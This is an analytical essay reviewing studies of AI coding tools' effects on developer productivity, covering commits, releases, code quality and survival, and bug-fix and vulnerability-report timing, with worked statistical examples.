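Surveys don't require persuading people to give up AI, but they depend on people's judgement of their own speed. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of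 any group.

### Why the estimates differ

The trials measure time per task and the event study measures commits per week, so comparing them requires a common scale. Taking 19% longer means completing 0.84 times as many tasks per hour, and taking 18% less time means completing 1.22 times as many. The event study's estimate for supervised agents is 2.09 times as many commits.

Better tools explain part of the gap between the event study and METR's first trial, which ended in June 2025, but much less of the gap between the event study and the second trial, which overlapped with much of it.

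The choice of people and tasks explains more of the difference. Developers in METR's first trial had made an average of 1,500 commits to their projects over five years, or about six a week. That would place them in the more active half of adopters in the event study, where supervised agents raised commits by 62% to 79% rather than 109%. Subtracting the whole Docker effect leaves roughly 40% to 55%. This is compatible with the result for METR's returning developers, whose interval reaches 61% more tasks per hour. The interval for the new recruits reaches only 18%, so selection would have to explain the rest. The event study also includes work on new projects, where AI may help most, and developers in it could switch to work that AI does well.

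Finally, METR measured hours per task, whereas Demirer and colleagues counted commits per week. Weekly commits can rise without any uplift if a developer enjoys working with AI and spends ten more hours a week on open-source code, or if she moves work from private to public repositories. But a developer who runs three agents at once may finish three tasks in an afternoon, even if each takes as long as it used to. Her weekly commits reflect that gain, which a measure of time per task can miss.

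## Following the gain from code to releases

A rise in weekly commits matters to users only if it leads to more finished software. Releases measure this better than commits, because someone usually has to review the changes, test them together and decide they are ready before publishing. An AI tool that writes wordier code or commits more often raises the number of lines or commits, but that alone doesn't produce more releases.

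### What else changes a release count

A project can publish more releases without doing more work. In September 2026 Google's Chrome browser moved from a release every four weeks to one every two, as Mason and Ravichandran announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026). This doubles the number of releases, but each one contains less. AI had some influence on the change, because automated bug-finding tools had increased the number of security patches and a shorter cycle gets patches to users sooner. But the doubling is not evidence that Chrome's developers write code faster.

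Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, switched from monthly to weekly releases in early 2026, after ten years on the monthly schedule. *How VS Code Builds with AI* (Boggan, 2026) reports 2,339 commits from January 1 to March 10, 2025, and 5,104 in the same period of 2026. At those rates, a monthly release in 2025 contained about 1,030 commits, and a weekly one in 2026 would contain about 520. The new schedule more than quadruples the number of releases, while commits roughly doubled.

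Release counts also depend on how a project numbers its versions. Many programs use three-part numbers such as 1.4.2, where the middle part counts larger updates and the last part counts patches. Suppose two projects each finish one larger update and 20 small fixes in a month. If one publishes each fix as its own patch and the other includes all the fixes in the larger update, the first has 21 releases and the second has one. Comparing a project with its own past is safer than comparing it with other projects, if it has kept the same release schedule and numbering.

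Automation can also make a release count nearly meaningless. If a script publishes a release after every merge, the count equals the number of merged pull requests. Test versions also inflate the count. The VS Code team, for example, publishes them twice on most days. An analyst can limit these distortions by counting at most one release per project per week, leaving out test versions, and recording how many pull requests each release contains.

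Even real releases may bring little improvement. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They then ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same language model. The share of bugs fixed did not rise significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With only 50 tasks, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement, and they tested only the program's main job, not changes such as a better interface.

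Release counts can also hide a gain, because merged changes wait for the next release. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) examined 162,653 pull requests in 87 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Merged pull requests reached users faster after adoption in only 51.3% of the projects, but the number of pull requests per release rose substantially. If AI also makes releases larger, a flat release count could hide a lot of extra work.

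### Effects at each stage

Demirer and colleagues applied their matched event study to every stage from lines of code to releases. The table gives the estimated percentage changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. It also includes Docker, the packaging tool they used as a placebo.

| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests opened | Repositories touched | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
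| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |
| Docker (no AI) | 183% | 68% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |

Economists call this shrinking of a gain attenuation. Autonomous agents are an exception at one stage, since they increase pull requests more than commits because they open pull requests themselves. The researchers did not estimate a separate release effect for these agents, because a release can't be divided between an agent's work and a person's. But most of the people behind the 20% figure for supervised agents had also adopted an autonomous one, so that figure probably includes some of the autonomous agents' contribution.

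The 741% gain in lines comes largely from people who had written little code before. When the researchers divided adopters into ten groups by their earlier output, the gain in lines ranged from about 13,100% in the least active group to −3% in the most active. In the second most active group, lines rose by 14%, commits by 25%, pull requests by 26% and releases by 10%. The researchers formed the groups separately for each measure, so these four figures do not describe exactly the same people. Demirer and colleagues describe the attenuation as robust across activity levels. Among the busiest developers, though, the gain does not shrink from lines to commits, only at later stages.

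### How reliable the release estimates are

To measure releases, the researchers listed the repositories each developer had committed to during the latest twelve weeks, then counted how many of them published at least one release in the current week. Ten releases by one project in a week therefore count once, which limits the effect of automated publishing. The count includes test versions but excludes packages uploaded to PyPI without a GitHub release.

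This method also credits developers with releases that other people prepared. Suppose a developer contributes to four projects that each publish a release every four weeks. She is credited with an average of one release a week. If an agent helps her contribute to a fifth project with the same schedule, her average rises by 25%, even though no project publishes more often. Adopters of supervised agents worked in 26% more repositories a week, so wider participation could explain the whole 20% gain in releases.

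Releases are also rare. The researchers measured each person's gain relative to their own earlier average, so they had to exclude anyone whose projects had no release in the eleven weeks before adoption. That left 3,522 of about 14,000 autocomplete adopters, and about 12% of the adoptions in the analysis of supervised agents. The 10% estimate for autocomplete has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. For supervised agents the interval is narrower, from 15% to 25%.

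Excluding these people creates two problems that the confidence intervals don't reflect. First, AI may help most with a developer's first release, and the estimate leaves out everyone who started from zero. Second, the 109% gain in commits and the 20% gain in releases describe different groups. Developers with regular releases were probably more active to begin with, and active developers gained less in commits, so part of the gap between the two gains may come from comparing different people. The researchers could check this by estimating the commit gain for only the people in the release sample.

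The average for supervised agents also hides large differences between tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, with a standard error of 6 points. Among Codex adopters, releases rose by only 0.2%, with a standard error of 4.3 points, even though the adopters' own commits rose by 94%. The estimated effect for GitHub's supervised agent was 1.3%, but its standard error of 8.2 points makes it compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a moderate rise.

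Activity bias is a more serious problem for releases than for commits. Docker adopters had 12% more releases, with a standard error of 4.7 points. If all of that were bias, the gain from supervised agents would fall to about 8%, with an interval from roughly −3% to 18%. This correction may be too large, because Docker makes software easier to package and could itself lead to more releases. Still, these data don't rule out a very small effect of AI on releases.

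Timing could make the estimates too low. The release gain built up gradually after adoption, as one would expect if new code takes months to reach users. Thirty weeks is too short to see the full effect on a project that publishes once or twice a year.

### A model of the human bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues use a mathematical model of their production hierarchy to explain why the gain shrinks from stage to stage. In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage below with further effort. If AI multiplies the supply of code but this effort stays the same, only part of the gain passes to the next stage.

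Let A be the factor by which output rises at one stage. The factor at the next stage, G, is

G = [w·A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w measures how much a stage depends on the input it receives from below. If w is 0.75, a 1% increase in that input raises the stage's output by 0.75%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra input from below can make up for a shortage of human effort. If σ is zero, a stage needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs a driver for each bus. If σ is between zero and 1, extra code helps less and less as it accumulates. If σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely replace human effort.

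The researchers used the autocomplete results to choose the weight and elasticity, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines. They assumed that both parameters are the same at every stage. The values that best reproduced the results were a weight of about 0.75 and an elasticity of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete raised lines by 228%, so A is 3.28. Raising 3.28 to the power −3 gives 0.028, so the expression in brackets is 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25, or 0.271. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so the model predicts a 54% rise in the number of files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives 1.30 for commits, and repeating the step gives 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases.

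The next table compares these predictions with the estimates. The predictions for supervised agents start from their 741% gain in lines of code and use the same two parameters.

| Stage | Autocomplete, estimated | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, estimated | Supervised agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
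| Repositories | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula also limits what faster coding can achieve. If AI supplied unlimited code, A^ρ would fall to zero and the bracket would shrink to 0.25, so files would rise by a factor of only 1.59, or 59%. After four more stages, the gain in releases would be about 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete. If the model is right, autocomplete has already had nearly all the effect on releases that a tool that only writes lines can have.

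### Testing the model

Supervised agents raised the number of files by 187%, far above the 59% limit. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these agents must also help directly at later stages, for example by editing several files at once or summarising changes for a reviewer. This is plausible, since agents do those things, but the researchers have no separate measure of how much agents help at each stage. Without one, a model that explains every excess this way is hard to refute, because wrong parameters would produce the same large errors.

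The researchers fitted the two parameters to only five estimates, all from people who adopted a single tool in 2022. The prediction for pull requests is 19%, about three standard errors above the estimate of 11%. The order of the stages is also doubtful. Pull requests don't combine to form repositories the way commits combine to form a pull request, and a developer can contribute to more repositories by dividing the same amount of work among them.

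The low elasticity depends heavily on the last two stages. With an elasticity of 1, each stage would pass on a constant fraction of the gain (measured in logarithms). The best-fitting weight would then be about 0.44, and the predicted gains would be about 5% for repositories and 2% for releases. The estimated gains are 14% and 10%, so a low elasticity fits better. But these gains are small enough that a modest activity bias could change the result.

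Docker poses a larger problem because its effects shrink in much the same way as autocomplete's, and are larger than autocomplete's for files, pull requests and releases. Even allowing for AI use among Docker's adopters and for Docker's own benefits, the similarity suggests that effects can shrink this way whenever developers become busier, even without a sudden abundance of AI-written code. Line counts vary enormously from week to week, while a project's release schedule may hardly change. The model's fit to the autocomplete results is therefore weak evidence that human effort limits the gain from AI.

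The formula also assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed. A developer who spends less time typing may spend more on testing and review, which would raise releases even if AI didn't help with those tasks. But her extra pull requests may take up other people's time and delay their releases. Demirer and colleagues call the assumption a significant simplification and do not claim to have identified the actual production function.

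Finally, the model's last stage represents the quality of the released software, but the data show only whether a release happened. If pull requests rise by 65% and releases by 20%, each release contains about 38% more pull requests (1.65 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.38), assuming both figures apply to the same projects and maintainers accept the same share. Users then receive considerably more new work than the release count implies, so the 20% figure is a poor measure of AI's total benefit to them, even if the estimate is correct.

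### Signs that the bottleneck is easing

The bottleneck seems to have moved between generations of tools. With autocomplete, the gain fell from 36% for commits to 11% for pull requests, then hardly changed for releases. With supervised agents, more of the gain remained at the pull request stage (65%), but it fell to 20% for releases. The researchers counted pull requests when developers opened them, so the drop from 65% to 20% includes any that were still waiting for review or never accepted. This fits their view that the bottleneck is moving from writing code to reviewing, integrating and distributing it.

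If human work at these later stages is the bottleneck, easing it should let release gains start to catch up with commit gains. That had not happened in these data, where the release gain was 28% as large as the commit gain for autocomplete and 19% as large for supervised agents. But the people in the study adopted agents in 2025, and some projects have since given agents much of the review. If people who adopted in late 2026 had 110% more commits and 80% more releases, that would be good evidence of a change.

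An analyst repeating the study with 2026 adopters would need a different comparison group. Demirer and colleagues took their controls from one year earlier, which would now be 2025, when many developers already had agents. The controls should therefore come from 2024 or before, although a longer gap leaves more room for other changes. The analyst would also have to check that releases had not become smaller. The time from merging a pull request to releasing it is a useful second measure, because it should fall if testing and publishing have become quicker.

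VS Code is one example of such a change inside a project. According to Boggan, agents there sort new bug reports, summarise commits for the release notes and review each pull request before a person does. One agent also opens the editor, tries a new feature, takes screenshots and fixes what looks broken. The team closed 8,402 issues from January 1 to March 10, 2026, up from 2,916 in the same period a year earlier. Fixes that used to wait three weeks for a release now reach users within days.

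Boggan writes that the team could not have released weekly a year earlier. Microsoft sells these AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in this account, but the public commit and issue counts support the claim that the team is handling more work. The move to weekly releases is weaker evidence, because the team chose the schedule. People still review the changes, mainly to judge whether they suit the product, and their review could become the next bottleneck if the number of pull requests keeps growing.

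## Measuring code quality

A team can merge more code and publish more releases yet make less progress if it later spends much of its time repairing rushed code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an estimate that maintenance makes up about 70% of the total cost of software. Suppose a program takes 30 hours to write and 70 to maintain. A tool that halves the writing time saves 15 hours, but a 22% rise in maintenance adds about 15 hours and cancels the saving. An estimate of uplift that ignores work after the merge or release can therefore have the wrong sign.

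### Quality signals and their blind spots

Public repositories contain the code itself as well as its history, so outsiders can measure quality in several ways.

| Signal | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Run a program that inspects code without executing it, and count the suspected faults | Faults that no rule describes; some warnings are false alarms |
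| Complexity score | Add points for each branch and loop, with extra points for nesting | Whether the task itself is complicated |
| Duplicated code | Lines in repeated blocks ÷ all lines | Copies with small alterations |
| Churn (later rewriting) | Recently written lines that someone changes within, say, two weeks ÷ lines written | Why the lines changed |
| Survival | Lines still unchanged at a given age ÷ lines added | Bad code that nobody has touched |
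| Reverts | Commits that undo an earlier commit ÷ all commits | Faulty changes that developers repair or remove by hand |
| Rejected pull requests | Pull requests closed unmerged ÷ all closed pull requests | Work that someone discarded before opening a request |

SonarQube, a widely used code checker, counts warnings and measures complexity and duplication. Its complexity score is meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow. Three "if" statements in a row score 3 points, but three nested one inside another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because the reader has to keep all three conditions in mind. SonarQube adds up warnings and complexity over the whole project, so both totals grow with the project even if the code is no worse per line.

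Measuring churn and survival requires following each line through later commits. Line numbers are unreliable for this because inserting a line at the top of a file renumbers every line below it. Rahman and colleagues found that tracking lines by number recorded about twice as many modifications as tracking the lines themselves. When they checked by hand, only 36% of the modifications recorded by number were real. Program-generated files can also distort the results, because regenerating one can replace every line at once. When generated and third-party files were included, the share of human lines that later changed rose from 30% to 50%. The share for agents hardly changed, since they had written few lines in such files.

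Rejection rates depend heavily on how people use each agent. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) found that maintainers merged a larger share of pull requests from Codex and Claude Code than from people, and a smaller share from Copilot and Devin. But Codex opens a pull request only after a person approves the work, so most of its failures are dropped before anyone can reject them in public, while Copilot can open a draft on its own. The median time to merge a Codex pull request was also under half a minute, too short for anyone to have reviewed the code on GitHub.

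### Speed and quality in the same projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that added a configuration file for the Cursor editor between January 2024 and March 2025. Cursor introduced its agent in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025. The researchers used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt Cursor in a given month. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had similar odds and the same main language but had not adopted Cursor, which gave 1,380 controls. They used the controls and the adopters' months before adoption to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor, and compared this with what it did up to August 2025.

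Agarwal and colleagues applied nearly the same method to agents that open pull requests, including Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Jules. Their data run to November 2025, and most of the projects adopted an agent in the spring or summer of that year. They separated 401 "agent-first" projects, which had no trace of an AI code editor, from 117 "editor-first" projects, which had used one before adopting an agent. The table gives the average monthly changes after adoption in both studies, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

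| Measure | Cursor | Agents, agent-first projects | Agents, editor-first projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | +36%* | +3% |
| Lines added | +29%* | +77%* | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30%* | +18%* | +19% |
| Complexity | +42%* | +35%* | +43%* |
| Duplicated code | +7% | +8% | −1% |

The speedup from Cursor was brief, which the averages don't show. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and after that there was no significant gain, while warnings and complexity stayed high. Poor quality may have slowed the projects down. In a second model, He and colleagues estimate how quality affects the number of lines a project adds the following month. Their coefficients imply that doubling complexity reduces that number by 39%, and doubling warnings reduces it by 33%. (The paper gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which are the increases the coefficients would imply if their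 signs were reversed.) A 42% rise in complexity would then reduce the lines added the following month by about 22%.

That is a serious drawback, but it is too small to explain why the gain vanished. In the same model, complexity would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel Cursor's effect on lines added. He and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. If so, the complicated code remained in the projects after the speed gain ended.

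The second model controls for project size, so it also helps to show whether the code got worse or there was just more of it. With that control, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings but raises complexity by about 9%. The extra warnings therefore came mostly from having more code to check, while some of the extra complexity came from how the code was written.

Editor-first projects seem to have ended up with much more complex code and no more output. This column is the least reliable in the table, because it rests on only 73 controls and complexity in these projects was already significantly higher two months before they adopted an agent. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge such early differences as a limitation. The agent-first estimates are based on far more projects.

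Some teams may avoid part of the damage to code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) reanalysed the same data, dividing the projects by whether they contained instruction files for AI tools. Among agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them, though commits rose in both. The files may not explain this difference, because the projects with them were also more popular and probably better run, and they may have used stronger models. The two estimates are also only about 1.3 standard errors apart if we treat them as independent, so the gap could be chance.

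### What happens to code after the merge

Project totals don't show whether the agents' own code is at fault. For that, researchers have to compare agent-written and human-written changes directly.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones from the AIDev dataset, which ends on August 1, 2025. Human requests typically changed more files and deleted more lines, but the difference in lines added was small. Descriptions matched the code about equally well in both groups. Ogenrwot and Businge also report that human requests had more commits, but their totals average about 18 commits per agent request and 5 per human one. A few very large agent requests could explain this, but the finding is hard to rely on. None of these measures shows whether the code was good.

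Popescu and colleagues found the opposite for size. They collected 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, written by people or by Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules or Devin. The median pull request changed about 60 lines when written by a person and 376 when written by Claude Code. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of projects. AIDev's human requests came from popular projects, whereas 40% of Popescu and colleagues' human requests came from repositories with no stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes".

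Popescu and colleagues then checked 1,560 commits from each agent and 1,560 from people, all from merged pull requests, after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits were more likely than any agent's to have all their added lines survive. The differences were statistically significant but small. Agent commits also had more churn, most of it within the first few days.

Large commits are less likely to pass this test, even when their code is equally stable. If each line has a 0.1% chance of changing, a 60-line commit stays intact 94% of the time and a 376-line commit only 69% of the time. Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's, so size can't explain its result. But the researchers started from an early commit in each pull request, before review, so some of the "rewriting" may be changes that reviewers asked for before the merge.

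Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, measured time from the merge instead. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 AIDev pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, and compared agent and human lines within the same project. Agent lines changed at a rate 17% lower than human lines. Copilot and Codex accounted for the difference, while Devin's code changed about as fast as people's. They gave every pull request equal weight because one human request had added more than 34,000 lines. When they weighted every line equally, the difference was no longer significant.

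In their November 2026 follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested 88 combinations of such choices on the same code. In all but one combination, code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, taken together, lasted about as long as human code or longer. Devin's code appeared to last longer than human code, equally long or less long, depending on the combination. A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines.

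They also repeated the comparison by Popescu and colleagues as closely as their data allowed. The share of lines still unchanged after three weeks was 77% for Cursor, 82% for Claude Code, 89% for Devin, 92% for people, 93% for Codex and 96% for Copilot. When they compared code within the same projects, only Copilot's differed significantly from people's, and it lasted longer. The raw ranking therefore partly reflects which projects use which agent, and it is poor evidence that one agent writes better code than another.

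Survival rates don't distinguish bug fixes from planned improvements. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) classified later commits by purpose to separate the two, using 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent and human lines changed at similar rates overall, but bug fixes changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Reverts were 42% more frequent for agent code, but they were so rare that the confidence interval runs from 43% less frequent to 254% more frequent.

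The higher correction rate is the best evidence so far that agents' merged code has more faults, but it is not strong. When Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own data, agent code had a 32% lower correction rate when they sorted commits by keywords and a 37% higher rate when language models sorted them. Neither difference was significant. Xia and Miller's sorting, however, closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 commits.

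Nearly all of this evidence concerns older agents. Even the follow-up from November 2026 examines code merged before August 2025. Only Xia and Miller's data reach into 2026, but their average covers thirteen months in which the tools changed rapidly. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a registered report from September, sets out a plan for a large study of how agents affect quality over time. Until someone completes such a study with current agents, the 2025 figures can help researchers decide what to measure, but they do not show how good agents' code is now.

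### Adjusting output for rework

An analyst can combine speed and survival in one figure by counting only the work that lasts:

adjusted gain = A × (s₁ / s₀)

A is the factor by which output rose, s₀ is the share of work that survived before the team used AI, and s₁ is the share that survives now.

Suppose a developer used to write 1,000 lines a month, and 90% of them were still in place three months later. With an agent, she produces 1,500 lines a month. She writes 500 of these herself, of which 90% survive, and the agent writes the other 1,000, of which 80% survive. That leaves 450 + 800 = 1,250 lasting lines, compared with 900 before. Counting only lasting lines reduces the gain from 50% to 39%. The 1,500 lines already include those that replace discarded ones, so this calculation counts the rework only once. The gain would disappear if the survival rate of the agent's lines fell to 45%.

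These survival rates are invented, and measured ones usually give a smaller adjustment. *Will It Survive?* reports that within 14 days of merging, projects had changed 8.3% of lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of people's. If an agent wrote all the code and raised output by 50%, the adjusted gain would be 52% for the first four agents and 46% for Devin. Using Claude Code's three-week survival rate of 82%, against 92% for people, the gain would be about 34%, but that comparison mixes different projects.

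Counting every changed line as waste overstates the problem, because developers also change good code to add features. With Xia and Miller's figures, a 50% gain falls to 48% if we subtract only the lines that bug fixes changed, so early rework alone is unlikely to turn a large gain into a loss. Complexity is the bigger worry, because it can slow all later work on a project, including work on lines that were not reworked.

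The adjustment doesn't correct for wordier code, because the extra lines may survive. An analyst can avoid this problem by applying the formula to completed tasks or pull requests instead of lines, and counting each as lost if developers later revert or largely rewrite it.

### Task choice, cheap experiments and AI maintainers

Developers may give agents different work from what they do themselves. If agents get the routine jobs, their code should last longer than people's even if the agents are worse programmers. If they get the rough prototypes, it should be replaced sooner. Rahman and colleagues tested this by comparing pull requests of the same type, such as bug fixes or new features, within the same project. Lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code still changed at a rate 23% lower than human lines, and the gap was almost the same without this restriction. The choice between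 fixes and features therefore doesn't explain the result. The labels don't record difficulty, though, so the comparison can't rule out that people keep the hardest fixes for themselves.

High churn can also be a sign of experimentation. When a new version takes ten minutes to produce, a sensible developer may try three and keep one. *Will It Survive?* found some support for this in its follow-up. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge, and 14 of a sample of 20 continued the original job or a series of similar ones. Experimentation is a weaker explanation for extra bug fixes, so an analyst should separate bug fixes from other changes before treating churn as a problem.

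The hardest objection to assess is that complexity matters less if AI maintains the code. He et al. concede that complexity scores were designed for code that people write, and may penalise code that machines can easily check. Their evidence that complexity slows projects down comes from 2024 and 2025, when people did most of the maintenance. In the AIDev projects, people made 88% of the commits that later changed agent code. Xia and Miller, whose data are more recent, found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. The two figures count different things in different projects, so they don't establish a trend.

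Researchers could test the objection by giving the same agent similar tasks in simple and complicated projects, then comparing its success rate and computing costs. If complexity made no difference, the rise in complexity scores would matter only where people still have to read the code. If the agent failed more often or needed many more attempts in complicated projects, their code would still be more expensive to maintain, though part of the added expense would be for computing instead of developers' time.

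## Measuring how fast bugs are fixed

Developers who work faster should also fix bugs sooner. Issue trackers record when each bug was reported and closed, so outsiders can measure the delay in thousands of projects. Wordier code and smaller commits inflate counts of lines and commits, but they don't shorten this delay. However, the average time to fix a bug can fall while the backlog of unfixed bugs grows.

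### The dates in a bug's life

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden life | a developer introduces the bug | someone finds it | code history, lists of affected versions |
| Reporting delay | someone finds it | they report it | rarely public |
| Repair time | they report it | a maintainer merges a fix | issue tracker, pull requests |
| Release delay | a maintainer merges the fix | the project releases it | release history, package registry |
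| Installation delay | the project releases it | a user installs it | download counts, very roughly |

Suppose the programmer with the date library introduced its leap-day bug in June 2021. A user found and reported it on February 29, 2024. She merged a fix on March 2 and released it on March 9, and a company that uses the library installed the new version in June. The bug stayed hidden for 32 months, the repair took two days, and the company took three months to install the fix. If an agent had cut the repair to two hours, the company would still have got the fix at almost the same time.

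Vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker can exploit, have the best records. Most published ones get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* charts these records since 2020 by reporting organisation. Some projects also keep their own lists. curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, has a security page, *CVEs*, that links to a table of the versions each flaw affects. The release date of the first affected version shows roughly when developers introduced the flaw.

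These sources often lack the date an analyst needs. Projects tend to publish a CVE record together with the release that fixes the flaw, so measuring from publication would give a repair time of about zero. In issue trackers, developers also close duplicate and mistaken reports, often quickly. If an analyst counts these closures as repairs, a team that receives more such reports will look faster.

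The date of the fix can be wrong too. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that several flaws in Anthropic's records seemed to have been patched before they were reported, which would make the repair time negative. The maintainers may have found those bugs independently. A first patch may also be incomplete. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a full fix without side effects, and their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw. Newer models have replaced both, and six hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary bugs. Still, an analyst should date a repair by the last patch a flaw needed, not the first.

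### Counting the bugs that are still open

Suppose users report 10 bugs to a project on the same day. A month later, developers have fixed six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 days, and four are still open. The fixed bugs took 5 days on average. Later, users report 20 bugs on one day. After a month, developers have fixed eight of them, each in 3 days, and 12 are still open. The average time to fix a bug has improved from 5 days to 3, but the share of bugs fixed within a month has fallen from 60% to 40%.

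The average is misleading because it leaves out the bugs that have waited longest. Each open bug's repair time is more than a month, but nobody knows how much more, a problem statisticians call censoring. It distorts recent data most, because a bug reported last week can enter the average only if someone fixed it within a week. The latest month therefore tends to look fast even if repair speed hasn't changed.

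A survival curve avoids this error by including the open bugs. It gives the share of all reported bugs that are still open at each age:

| Days since report | First batch still open | Second batch still open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 30 | 40% | 60% |

Compared with the first batch, developers had fixed a larger share of the second by day 3, an equal share by day 5 and a smaller share from day 6 on. They had fixed half of the first batch by day 6, but hadn't fixed half of the second after a month. They fixed six bugs in the first batch and eight in the second, so their output rose by a third while the number of reports doubled.

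Real bugs arrive on different days, so developers have had less time to fix some than others. The Kaplan–Meier estimator allows for this:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the estimated share of bugs still open t days after the report. For each day of age, d is the number of bugs that developers fixed at that age, and n is the number that were still open just before it and that the analyst has been able to follow that long. Suppose users had reported six of the 12 open bugs in the second batch only two days before the count. The analyst can't yet know whether developers will fix those six by day 3, so n is 14 instead of 20. The estimated share still open after three days is 1 − 8/14, or 43%. The raw share of 60% makes the project look slower than it is.

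The estimator assumes that developers will fix recently reported bugs at the same rate as they fixed earlier ones at the same age. This assumption fails when a backlog is growing, because recent reports join a longer queue. An analyst can reduce the problem by drawing a separate curve for each quarter's reports. She should also leave out invalid reports, but can identify them only after someone has assessed them.

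### Why AI affects both reports and repairs

AI can lengthen the time it takes to fix a bug even while it helps developers fix more of them, because it also helps find bugs. Suppose a project receives 10 valid reports a week, fixes 10 and has 20 open. If developers take bugs in order, a new one waits about two weeks (20 ÷ 10). AI then doubles the reports to 20 a week and raises fixes by 50%, to 15. The backlog grows by five a week and reaches 120 after 20 weeks, when a new report waits about eight weeks (120 ÷ 15), four times as long as before.

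AI can also shorten the measured repair time by doing some of the work before the bug is reported. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a batch of reports from Anthropic's scanning service that came with test cases to reproduce each problem and, in many cases, a suggested patch. A maintainer who starts from a good patch finishes sooner, but the measured repair time excludes the time spent writing that patch.

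### The surge in vulnerability reports

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, about twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures also roughly doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. VulnCheck's total had been 93,450 only four days before it gave the higher figure. Growth that fast would be about five times August's daily rate, so the two totals probably use different definitions or cut-off dates, but both are roughly double the 2025 total.

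Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. This is good evidence that AI speeds up one engineering task, finding security flaws, although more people may also be looking. The surge doesn't necessarily mean that software is getting worse. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco Talos researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has searched existing code. Researchers can test whether the flaws come mainly from old code by measuring how long they went unnoticed. If they do, developers should have introduced most of them years ago, whereas most should date from 2025 or later if AI-written code is the main source.

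Many of the extra flaws may be minor. Talos found that published vulnerability records rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in attacks rose 37%. The gap may also be because attackers couldn't use so many new flaws at once.

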